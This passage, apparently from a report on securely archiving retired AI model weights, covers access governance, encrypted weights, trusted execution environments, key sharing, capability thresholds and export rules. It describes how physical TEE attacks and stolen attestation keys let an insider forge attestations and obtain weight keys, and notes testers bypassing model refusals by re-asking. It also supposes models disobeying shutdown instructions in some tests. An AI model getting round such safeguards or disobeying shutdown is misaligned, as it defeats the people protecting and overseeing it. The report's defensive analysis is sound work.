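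Kembery and colleagues warn that overly restrictive access could centralise power and stifle critical research. Delay could do particular harm to safety research if present models are fairly harmless and later ones are not. They also doubt that companies will manage access responsibly when this conflicts with their duties to shareholders. They acknowledge that there is little evidence about the effects of different access policies, so their argument rests largely on incentives. It is still believable, especially since Hurel and colleagues found that decisions about access for outside evaluators remain ad hoc.

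Slow approval could hinder research as much as refusal, because experiments on a model's internals usually proceed by trial and error. If a project takes 20 rounds of experiments and a committee needs two weeks to review each, the reviews alone take 40 weeks. NDIF's jobs can run in a fraction of a second. An archive could come closer to that speed by approving a project once, checking the code for each round automatically and reserving human review for results that leave the enclave.

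Someone other than the model's developer could decide who gets access. Shevlane notes that developers could hand access decisions to other organisations, or that governments could regulate those decisions. Bau wants hosts with no stake in the outcome. An archive's deposit agreement could limit the developer's objections to specific grounds, such as the release of dangerous instructions or of design secrets still in use. A panel that the developer didn't appoint could then decide within 30 days, and the archive could publish the number of refusals and the reasons for them.

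The people who review experiments would also see researchers' unpublished ideas. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but stay out of their organisation's competitive decisions. If the developer's staff had to help with a review, they could work under the same rule.

None of this can force a developer to deposit a model, and some developers may demand a veto over research topics in return. An archive should probably refuse, because accepting would mean taking on the risk of theft without offering researchers much independence. A veto on narrow security grounds is easier to accept, even if the developer occasionally abuses it, since outsiders currently have no white-box access to closed models. This arrangement is worse if the developer would otherwise have published the weights, because researchers would need permission to study a model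 they could have studied freely.

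## Encrypted weights, confidential computing and divided keys

If the weights are encrypted and the key is stored elsewhere, an administrator who steals a two-terabyte drive from the archive can't use the data on it. But a typical key is only 32 bytes long. Somebody could copy it onto a slip of paper, and no limit on outgoing data would be low enough to stop them. An archive that encrypts its weights can therefore worry less about theft of the file, but it has to guard the key much more closely.

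### At rest, in transit and in use

Weights are at rest while they sit on a drive, in transit while they move between machines, and in use while a chip computes with them. Kerner (2026) writes in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that companies have encrypted data at rest and in transit for years, but this protection disappears once a model starts processing the data.

Encryption at rest matters most for an archive. If researchers use a model for 100 hours a year, its weights are at rest nearly 99% of the time. The archive would normally use two keys, one to encrypt the weights and another to encrypt the first key. When somebody with access to the second key leaves, the archive can replace that key in moments without re-encrypting the weights.

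Each model should have its own keys. In *Confidential Inference Systems*, Pattern Labs and Anthropic (2025) warn that a stolen key may expose everything it encrypted, and that weights are too large for some ciphers to encrypt safely under one key. AES-GCM, a widely used cipher, accepts at most about 69 gigabytes in a single message, so an archive would have to encrypt a 2-terabyte model in at least 30 pieces.

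If the developer delivers the weights on a drive, it can encrypt them and send the key separately, so that anyone who steals the parcel cannot use the weights.

Weights are hardest to protect while in use, because chips normally compute on unencrypted numbers. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for large AI models, so the weights have to be decrypted somewhere. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can then read them. Confidential computing confines the decrypted weights to a protected part of the hardware.

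### One session, from stored file to erased key

Suppose an archive has approved an experiment on a 2-terabyte model. The archive stores the encrypted file, and a separate organisation runs the key service, a computer that holds the key and controls its release.

The archive starts a program for loading and running models inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the part of a processor whose memory even the machine's operating system can't read. Engineers often call a TEE a secure enclave, which is different from a research enclave, a whole facility with staff. The hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of the program, called a measurement.

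The key service sends the machine a random number that the service will accept only once. The hardware replies with an attestation, a statement containing the measurement, the random number and a temporary public key. The hardware signs this statement with its own secret key, and a chain of certificates links the signature to the chip's manufacturer. Anyone can use the temporary public key to encrypt a message that only this TEE can read.

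The key service then checks the signature, looks for the measurement on its list of approved programs and makes sure that nobody has revoked the hardware's certificates. It also checks the random number to make sure that the statement isn't a recording from an earlier session. The machine gets the model's key only if every check passes, and the service encrypts that key with the temporary public key before sending it.

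The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and passes them through an encrypted channel to the AI chips, which need protected memory of their own. After the experiment runs and the archive's staff review the results, the program erases the key and the decrypted weights. The encrypted file stays on its drive throughout.

Erasure is harder to prove than the other steps. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by Imran Siddique of the confidential-computing company OPAQUE, cautions that a program's record that it discarded a key doesn't prove the memory has been cleared. An archive could switch the machine off after each session, which clears ordinary memory within minutes.

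The security of the session depends heavily on where the key service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three possibilities:

- **A cloud company's own key service** is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the account can change one rule and give themselves the key.
- **A machine that the developer controls** avoids that problem. It is difficult to build securely, and if the developer went bankrupt, the archive could no longer open the file.
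- **A key service inside the TEE** keeps the key within the protected hardware. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the service would have to run continuously and hold the key in memory. A power cut could then destroy the key, which would be a nuisance for a developer with another copy of the model but might be fatal for an archive.

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until somebody needs it. This suits archives because they can schedule sessions days in advance.

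### Who can still reach the weights

| Party | With encryption at rest only | With confidential computing as well |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with the drive | Can't read the weights without the key | The same |
| The archive's administrators | Can read the weights during a session | Can't, unless they tamper with the hardware or find a flaw |
| A cloud company that rents out the machines | Can read the weights during a session | Can't, with the same exceptions |
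| Whoever writes or builds the loading program | Can hide a way to copy the weights | Still can, though others can check the program |
| Whoever controls the key service | Can release the key | Still can |
| The chip makers | Could build in a hidden flaw | Still could, and could also help forge an attestation |

With confidential computing, the developer no longer has to trust the archive's administrators or its cloud company, at least in theory, but has to put more trust in the chip makers. *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) considers it fairly safe to assume that a manufacturer would not attack all its customers at once, but does not dismiss the risk. A narrower danger is that a government might order a manufacturer to vouch for one untrustworthy machine. The owner of an old chatbot can probably accept that risk, but a government may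 not want its most dangerous models to depend on chips from a company under another government's control.

The loading program also needs careful checking, because attestation shows only which program is running. Siddique points out that a program able to export the weights can still do so if the key service has approved it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that every party be able to read the program's source code and build it independently. If the build is fully reproducible, the developer and the archive should get identical files, and a difference would show that somebody had added something.

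Research on a model's internals makes this harder. Pattern Labs and Anthropic designed their system for producing answers and left interpretability research out of its scope. Their program does one fixed job, whereas each researcher brings new code. If that code were part of the measured program, every experiment would change the measurement and need a new approval. A better choice might be a fixed program that accepts only operations on a permitted list, much as NDIF's service does. The measurement would then stay the same, and the program could refuse any request to save the weights.

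### Designs that an archive could borrow

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe their 2025 design as a sketch, not a complete security review. They note that an insecure backup could defeat the whole design. They also don't cover the security of the connections between AI chips. A 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so an archive would have to secure those connections before it could protect a large frontier model.

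OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* focuses more on who decides how a model may be used. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, proposed to the US government that a company put its model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and share control with others. In one example, the company, a national regulator and an ethics committee each have a vote, and the TEE runs the model only if at least two approve. An archive could give the votes to the developer, itself and an independent panel, so that the developer couldn't by itself block a study that might embarrass it. OpenMined said that most of the system's parts existed but the full system did not, and thought it could be ready for large-scale use in two to three years.

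OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard from September 2026, is the design closest to an archive's needs. The manifest is a file that identifies a model's weights and lists the programs and hardware that may decrypt them. Both the developer and the custodian sign it. The trusted execution environment (TEE) must renew its permission regularly, and must stop running the model and wipe the key if the permission lapses.

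*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that OPAQUE told Help Net Security it had tried the key exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration doesn't show that any hardware kept a secret, because it runs in one ordinary Python process with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check only whether the reference software follows its own rules. In Siddique's run, the software correctly released the placeholder key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one.

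The renewal rule could also let the developer stop all research on the model by refusing to renew, whatever the deposit agreement said. The archive should therefore insist that an independent party control the renewals.

Commercial products already use the same approach. In March 2026, the AI infrastructure company Corvex announced a service that releases keys for model weights only after attestation (Corvex, 2026). Kerner reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, now offers a service that hides customers' data even from Cohere, and plans to publish its serving software for independent auditors. The service protects customers' data, not the weights, but an archive might be able to adapt the software once it is published.

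The largest developers may also build systems that an archive could copy. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on LessWrong, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. It argues that thieves would then have to break the same protections to steal the weights or read users' questions. Developers would have a strong commercial reason to maintain those protections, which an archive could never afford to develop alone.

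### How much slower the experiments would be

Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) measured the delay from running Qwen-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion weights, in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on Nvidia's H100. With inputs of around 8,000 tokens, the TEE added just under 1% to the response time. At that rate, a ten-hour experiment would take about six minutes longer.

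That model takes up about 64 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so it fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. The test is weak evidence about a model spread over dozens of chips, or about newer hardware such as Nvidia's Blackwell. Hazy Research also describes its software as an unaudited prototype for measuring delays. An archive should run its own test with a white-box experiment, which may move much more data than a chat.

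Decryption also delays the start of each session. A machine that decrypts 4 gigabytes a second would need more than eight minutes to decrypt a 2-terabyte model. Researchers could accept this delay, and probably a slowdown much larger than 1%, if they had no other way to study the model's internals.

### When the custodian has a screwdriver

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors. SecurityWeek reported that the attacker needs physical access to the machine to install a device between the processor and its memory. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and the researchers extracted secret keys even from some fully updated machines that still counted as trusted.

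Some of those were attestation keys, which the hardware uses to sign its statements. The researchers also used them to bypass Nvidia's confidential computing, running AI programs without TEE protection while still passing the checks. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations.

Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, also extracts secrets and requires someone to install a device in the machine. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proper fix for both attacks would require changes to the processor's memory-encryption hardware, and waiting for such a fix is unrealistic. An earlier consumer version of Intel's technology resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance.

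A company that rents machines from a large cloud provider may not worry much about physical attacks. Its likely attackers are hackers on the internet or other customers, who can't open the server, and the provider has guards and a reputation to protect. Physical attacks are a greater concern at an archive. The developer wants confidential computing because it doesn't fully trust the archive, but the archive owns the building and its staff can spend months alone with the machines.

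An administrator with a stolen attestation key could run an unapproved program on an ordinary computer and sign a statement that the approved program was running in a TEE. The key service would then release the model's key, and the administrator could decrypt the whole file. OPAQUE's manifest wouldn't prevent this either. Help Net Security notes that a signature made with a stolen key looks the same as one made by the hardware.

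Corvex therefore overstated the protection its service offers when it announced the service five months after *TEE.fail*. Its co-founder Seth Demsey called the protection "a certainty", but the service combines Intel's TEE with Nvidia's confidential computing, both of which the researchers had defeated.

Confidential computing can still protect an archive's weights from remote hackers and from employees who have an administrator's password but no opportunity to open the machine. It also makes theft harder for people who can open the machine, but the developer still has to trust everyone who could work on the hardware unobserved.

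The archive could reduce that group by putting the machines in another company's data centre, in a locked cage that only two people together can open. The key service would then need to verify where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) is about proving that a protected program is running in a data centre, while *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse the machines. An endorsement from the archive itself would provide little assurance, because the archive is the party whose honesty is in doubt. The key service could also check each request against a calendar of approved sessions and raise an alarm if somebody asked for a key on an unscheduled day.

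Some attacks don't require physical access. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists several flaws that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's TEEs between 2023 and 2025. It includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, and the key service should then refuse machines that haven't installed it.

### Dividing the key among five holders

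A dishonest administrator can do very little with the stored file if nobody at the archive has the whole key. Threshold key sharing, a form of secret sharing, divides the key so that a set number of holders can rebuild it but a smaller group cannot. The archive needs to divide only the key, so each holder stores about 32 bytes instead of the 2-terabyte share that would result from dividing the weights in the same way.

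The usual method for dividing a key comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir, who published it in 1979. If the key is 7 and any three of five people should be able to recover it, the person dividing it chooses two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, to make the formula 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*². Each of the five holders receives one of its values for *x* = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72.

Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out the key, 7. The first three would calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34. Two holders can't work it out, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through both their points. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic with remainders, which ensures that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

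If thieves have a 5% chance of compromising each holder, independently of the others, their chance of getting at least three shares is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

This is about a fortieth of the risk with a single holder. The same calculation gives the chance of losing the key by accident. The archive can't rebuild the key once three shares are lost, and if each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share, the probability of that is again about 0.12%. The two probabilities are equal only because three is a majority of five.

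| Shares needed | Thieves get the key | The archive loses the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 (everyone has the whole key) | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |

An archive with the only surviving copy of a harmless model might require only two of five key shares to unlock it, because loss would be worse than theft. For a more dangerous model that the developer also keeps, requiring four of five would make more sense. Holders might also refuse to provide their shares. Under a three-of-five rule, any three holders could block access this way, so the developer and its allies shouldn't have three shares between them.

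These figures depend on the holders being independent. If there were also a 1% chance that one event would expose all five shares, the risk of theft would rise from 0.12% to about 1.1%. The event could be a flaw in a password manager that all the holders use or a court order in a country where they all live. The shares would be safer with a developer, a university, a national library, a law firm and the archive, spread over several countries, than with five colleagues.

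Dividing the key does not protect it during a session, because a machine needs the whole key to decrypt the weights. If the holders typed their shares into an ordinary laptop, its owner could copy the reassembled key. Each holder should instead check the TEE's attestation and send their share directly to the TEE. The key would then be exposed to the physical attacks on TEEs, but only in sessions that at least three holders have approved, and a stolen attestation key alone wouldn't decrypt the file.

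Asking three organisations to take part in every session may be too slow for a busy archive. If they automate their approval, they have to keep their key shares on internet-connected computers, where thieves can reach them more easily. As a compromise, they could approve a month of sessions at a time, but the working key would then be exposed for the whole month.

A simpler alternative is to give nobody permanent access and require everyone to ask a colleague for time-limited access. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends this for AI developers, and even small companies can do it. But software enforces the rule, so whoever controls the software can change it, whereas someone with only one share of a divided key can't reconstruct the key alone.

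### Keeping a key for fifty years

Ciphers can become breakable over time. In 1998, a purpose-built machine broke DES, which the US government had adopted as a standard in 1977. An archive can re-encrypt its own files when a cipher begins to look weak, but not copies that have already been stolen. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves may keep encrypted weights until they can decrypt them with a better computer, a mathematical discovery or a stolen key.

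A large enough quantum computer would break the public-key methods that many systems now use to exchange keys, but most cryptographers expect it to weaken ciphers such as AES-256 much less. A thief who had copied only the encrypted drive would therefore probably gain little from such a computer, but one who had also recorded the key service's messages might eventually decrypt one of them and recover the key.

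An archive can defend against this by using quantum-resistant methods from the start, as Corvex says it does for its key exchange. In June 2026 the US government ordered that federal systems switch to such methods, with a target of 2031, according to Zawya's *TII founding partner of a new global standard* (2026).

The archive should treat the loss of an encrypted drive as a serious incident, because thieves who steal the key a year later can open their copy immediately. Changing the archive's key after the theft doesn't protect the stolen copy. A thief who had to wait until 2056 to decrypt a model from 2026 would probably find much better ones available for free.

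Hardware would cause problems sooner, because today's AI chips will have failed or become impossible to replace long before fifty years have passed, and a manufacturer may stop supporting its attestation service even earlier. If the only key is locked inside one of those chips, the archive will lose the model when it loses the chip. The holders could prevent this by combining their shares to rebuild the key for a new machine, but RAND's strictest security level forbids any such means of recovery.

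New hardware will need new software, and somebody has to add that software's measurement to the approved list. OPAQUE's manifest carries both the developer's and the custodian's signatures, so the deposit agreement should name a successor to sign if the developer no longer exists. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that anyone who can edit the rules for releasing the key can in effect decrypt the model, so changes to the list should need as many approvals as releasing the key.

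Old software also has to be removed from the list of approved programs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attackers who bring back a retired program with a known flaw and use it to obtain the key. Removing old software conflicts with exact replication, since a researcher in 2046 may want to run the model with its 2026 software. The archive could run the old code inside a newer, approved program that gives it no access to the key or the network, but somebody would have to keep that combination working.

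Forgetfulness may be the greatest threat to the key. People retire, law firms merge, and a successor throws away an envelope without knowing what it contains. If each holder has a 5% chance a year of losing their share and nobody checks, the chance that at least three shares are lost after ten years is about 32%. If the holders test their shares every year and issue a new set whenever any are missing, that chance falls to about 1.2%.

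The same yearly routine protects against theft, because the holders can create five new shares of the same key that don't work with the old ones. A thief who stole one share in 2027 and two in 2031 couldn't reconstruct the key, provided the holders had destroyed their old shares each time.

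## Archiving only models below a capability threshold

Enclaves, encryption and divided keys make theft harder but can't rule it out. An archive can also limit the damage from a theft by excluding the models a thief could do the most harm with. This requires a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability above which a model needs stronger protection or, in this case, stays out of the archive.

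The threshold can be absolute or relative. Under an absolute threshold, the archive accepts a model only if it can't give serious help with a named harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's network. Under a relative threshold, the archive accepts a model if people can already download an open-weight model that would help them just as much.

### An outdated model can still be dangerous

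An absolute threshold and a relative one give different answers for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on February 5, 2026. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity in its system card, meaning it might seriously help an attacker. Four months later, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on short cyber tasks. An archive with an absolute threshold at High would refuse GPT-5.3-Codex, while one that applied a relative threshold to those tasks would accept it.

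GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was still six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability in October 2026. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports on its findings page *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 could turn newly published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A retired closed model of the same strength could also do this, despite being outdated.

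The thresholds can also conflict in the opposite direction. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it was well ahead of any model the public could download, but it probably couldn't have given an attacker much serious help.

| Model and date | Absolute threshold | Relative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, now | Accept | Accept |
| GPT-4, on its release in 2023 | Probably accept | Refuse |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, after GLM-5.2's release | Refuse, if the line is at High | Accept, on short cyber tasks |
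| Claude Mythos Preview, on its release in April 2026 | Refuse | Refuse |

If the archive only wants to limit what a thief would gain, a model that passes either test is acceptable in principle.

The main weakness of the relative test is that two equally capable models may not be equally useful to a criminal. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed. Even at 4 bits per weight, it needs 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A stolen model with 300 billion weights would need only two, so it could add to the danger even if it was no more capable than Kimi K3. A relative test should therefore compare the cost of running the models as well as their abilities.

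### How far behind the open-weight models are

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its aggregate index of model capabilities. In October 2025, it estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points.

AISI looked only at cyber ability and found a lag of four to seven months. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

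Developers have tended to keep models in service longer than this. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT about 21 months after releasing it, and Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 after about 22. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129 on Epoch's index, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152. Most models will probably pass a relative test of general ability by the time their developers retire them.

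But an average lag isn't enough to determine whether a particular model passes. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. AISI also ran both models through a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, and overall it got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5. With GLM-5.2 as the comparison, Opus 4.6 would pass a relative test on short tasks but fail it on long attacks. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

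The lag between open and closed models can also look small even when the strongest closed models are well ahead. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and another institute then tested Kimi K3 together. It did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

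An archive also can't rely on the lag to decide how long to wait. If it accepted every model seven months after release, it would take Claude Mythos Preview in November 2026. AISI describes that model as one of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, and cautions that its lag estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the jump. AISI also warns against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other abilities, so a model below the archive's threshold for cyber ability could still be far ahead of every open-weight model in biology.

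An archive that uses a relative threshold has to compare each retired model with a specific open-weight model, separately for each harm of concern.

### Borrowing the developers' classifications

An archive could set an absolute threshold using the levels that developers already assign to their own models. OpenAI's safety framework has two levels: High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open new ones. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, about seven months after GPT-5.3-Codex became its first launch at High.

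Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". An archive that accepted everything below CB-2 could end up with such a model, so CB-1 would be a safer cutoff.

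These levels have other drawbacks for an archive. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High only as a precaution, which is sensible before a launch but could permanently keep a fairly harmless model out of an archive. The two companies' scales don't match, so an archive that took deposits from both would need to decide which Anthropic level corresponds to High. GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out before either company had published such a framework, so somebody would have to run new tests on models of that age. Testing should be cheap for GPT-3 because it is far less capable than current models.

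A developer might also overstate a model's capabilities to keep it away from outsiders. Before a launch, it has the opposite incentive, because a high rating can delay sales. An archive should therefore give more weight to a rating from before the launch than to a higher one issued just as the deposit falls due.

### Why a low rating can expire

A capability rating describes what testers could get a model to do with the tools available at the time. The stored weights don't change, but people learn to get more capability from them.

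An old model can succeed at tasks it failed when it was new if a program lets it search the web, run code and check its own work. Someone who has the weights could also train the model further, either on laboratory protocols that its developer left out of its training data or on the answers of a newer and stronger model.

Removing a safeguard, by contrast, restores an ability the model already had. AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused a cyber task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. An archive should therefore rate a model as it would behave without refusals.

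An illustration with invented numbers shows how the two thresholds can change places. Suppose a closed model scores 40 on a scale of dangerous ability when it retires, the absolute threshold is 50, and better tools add 3 points a year. The best open-weight model scores 36 and gains 8 points a year, including what it gains from better tools. After *t* years, the open-weight model catches up when:

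36 + 8*t* = 40 + 3*t*

This gives *t* = 0.8, or a little under ten months. The retired model crosses the absolute threshold when 40 + 3*t* = 50, after about three years and four months. It therefore passes only the absolute test at retirement and only the relative test four years later.

A relative pass is usually the more durable of the two, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The pass could still expire if somebody found a training method that worked much better on the archived model than on the open-weight one.

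A model can also become more or less dangerous as the world changes, depending on the type of harm. Software makers fix the flaws that an old model learned about in training, although a model that can read new code, as GLM-5.3 could, doesn't depend on those flaws. People can't be patched against a pathogen the way software can, so the biological knowledge in a retired model may be nearly as dangerous in 2046 as it is today, unless vaccines and screening of DNA orders improve a great deal.

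### The European rule for overtaken models

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, already contains a relative threshold. Under Commitment 6 of its safety and security chapter, signatories protect their most capable models against theft and unauthorised release, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights the public can download.

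For every other model, the signatory has to keep protecting the weights until they are public or it has securely deleted them, even if it retires the model first. Post-market monitoring, as the chapter defines it, ends when the signatory withdraws the model from the market, so the signatory may have to guard a retired model for decades after that monitoring stops.

Each signatory also sets a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders and outside criminals, whom the chapter describes as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This is close to the attacker that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. The chapter does not bind archives, but it calls for signatories to keep a register of every place where their unreleased weights are stored. A developer that deposited a model still covered by Commitment 6 would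 be wise to list the archive's copy in it and require equivalent protection in its contract with the archive.

The exemption is less precise than an archive needs. It is based on general capabilities, which leaves unclear how to treat a model that is worse than an open-weight model at most things but better at designing pathogens. An archive could apply the same rule separately to each type of harm.

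An archive should test what models can do rather than rely on how much computing went into them. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department introduced export controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computer operations. As Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains, the rule exempted closed models less powerful than the most powerful published one, but it measured power by training operations. Epoch estimates, speculatively, that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It puts the open-weight Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴, about a ninetieth as many, yet Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher on Epoch's index. The American rule would have counted Grok 4 as far more powerful.

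### The export restrictions of June 2026

A government can also impose its own threshold with almost no warning. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could receive its Mythos and Fable models. Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it couldn't quickly block only foreigners, so it switched the models off for everyone.

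Commerce has often used such private letters to restrict chip sales to particular customers. But the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5. It lifted all remaining restrictions on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

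The January 2025 rule on weights is also no longer in force. Commerce never enforced it, and a new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 formally removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new rule covers advanced chips and remote access to them. Archives therefore seem to face no standing American export control written specifically for model weights, but Commerce could send another letter at any time.

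Under such a letter, an American developer that had promised a model to a foreign custodian, such as the new archive in St. Gallen, would need a licence to deliver the file. If the archive already had the file, the letter might still apply, because the June letter also covered re-exports and transfers within a country. Dividing a key among holders in several countries, which protects it against a single court order, could raise the same problem.

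Researchers might lose access even if the weights never left the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter treated use of a model over the internet as a controlled release. An American enclave might therefore have had to block its foreign users, whether a professor in Zurich or a Canadian doctoral student in Boston.

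The legal basis for this is doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had advised companies for years that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce the power to regulate remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. But an archive can't count on winning such a case quickly, so its deposit agreement should say that the archive will seal the file and suspend affected researchers if a licence requirement appears. The archive could also apply for the kind of exemption that the trusted partners received.

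### What a threshold would keep from researchers

An archive with a capability threshold would often exclude the models whose safety results most need checking. If a historian or regulator later wanted to know whether Anthropic was right to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release, the best evidence would be the model itself, which the archive wouldn't have.

Excluding models above the threshold also makes their ratings harder to check. If an archive excludes every model that OpenAI rates High, nobody can use the archive to check whether those ratings were right.

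A threshold would also limit research that compares models. Suppose a researcher finds that models scoring 130, 140 and 150 on some index disobey a shutdown instruction in 1%, 2% and 4% of tests. She might predict 8% for a model that scores 160. If the threshold is 155, she can't use the archive to test that prediction, even though people most want to know how the strongest models behave.

Open-weight models can fill part of the gap. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits in the institutes' tests, so researchers can study a fairly dangerous model without anyone's permission. They can learn a good deal about dangerous abilities in general, but they can't test claims about Mythos Preview by experimenting on Kimi K3.

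This drawback is a strong argument against permanently excluding models but a much weaker one against making researchers wait, because the findings will still be worth checking in ten years.

### Excluding, waiting or testing again

Permanently excluding models above the threshold is the simplest policy. It requires one decision per model and creates no additional copies of their weights. But it applies equally to a model that open-weight models will soon surpass and one that could help kill millions of people.

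With delayed deposit, the developer keeps the weights offline and hands them over later. A fixed date is easy to enforce and needs no testers. Five years after retirement would be many times the average open-weight lag, though whether that is long enough for any particular model would still be a guess. The weights might also be lost during the wait. If we assume, purely for illustration, a 3% chance each year that the developer fails or loses the file, the chance of losing the model within five years is about 14%.

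Periodic reassessment uses a test instead of a set date. Each year, an outside body such as AISI or CAISI could compare the retired model with the best open-weight model on each named harm. It would run the comparison on the developer's machines so that no copy has to move. The archive would receive the model once it passed the test.

Each new test gives a dangerous model another chance to pass by mistake. If a model that should fail has a 2% chance of passing each year, the chance that it passes at least once in twenty years is about 33%. Requiring two passes in a row would cut this to under 1% if the errors were independent. But testers who overlook a danger one year may well overlook it the next, so a different team should run the second test.

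Reassessment has to continue after a model is deposited. Similarly, the European code says a signatory may skip some evaluations for a model that is no riskier than an established "safe reference model", but if the reference model loses that status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the evaluations it skipped. Six months is too long for an archive that learns of a new way to make an old model dangerous. The archive should block researchers' access to the model at once and restore it only after a new test.

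For most retired models, the best arrangement is probably a deposit agreement that the developer signs at retirement. The agreement would require a relative test each year and keep the weights offline until the model passes. Where a mistake could kill very many people, the archive should also require the model to pass an absolute test by a wide margin. Some models may never qualify, and the developer might consider deleting even its own copy of the most dangerous ones.

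The deposit agreement should bind any later owner of the company, and the developer should publish its reasons each time a model fails the test and is judged too dangerous to deposit. Otherwise a developer could avoid the deposit for decades by saying each year that the model was still too dangerous.

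## Keeping no additional copy: proof of retention and deletion

When only the developer holds a retired model, outsiders have only the developer's word that the file still exists. Anthropic, for example, has promised to keep its released models, but nobody outside the company can check. A cryptographic technique called proof of retrievability could let an auditor check without receiving a copy. The auditor occasionally asks the developer questions that it can answer only if it still has the file.

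Supporters of this idea are right that it carries less risk of theft than escrow, because nobody makes another copy. But the model still has only one custodian, who may lose it, and the proof doesn't entitle any researcher to use it.

### Questions that only the file's holder can answer

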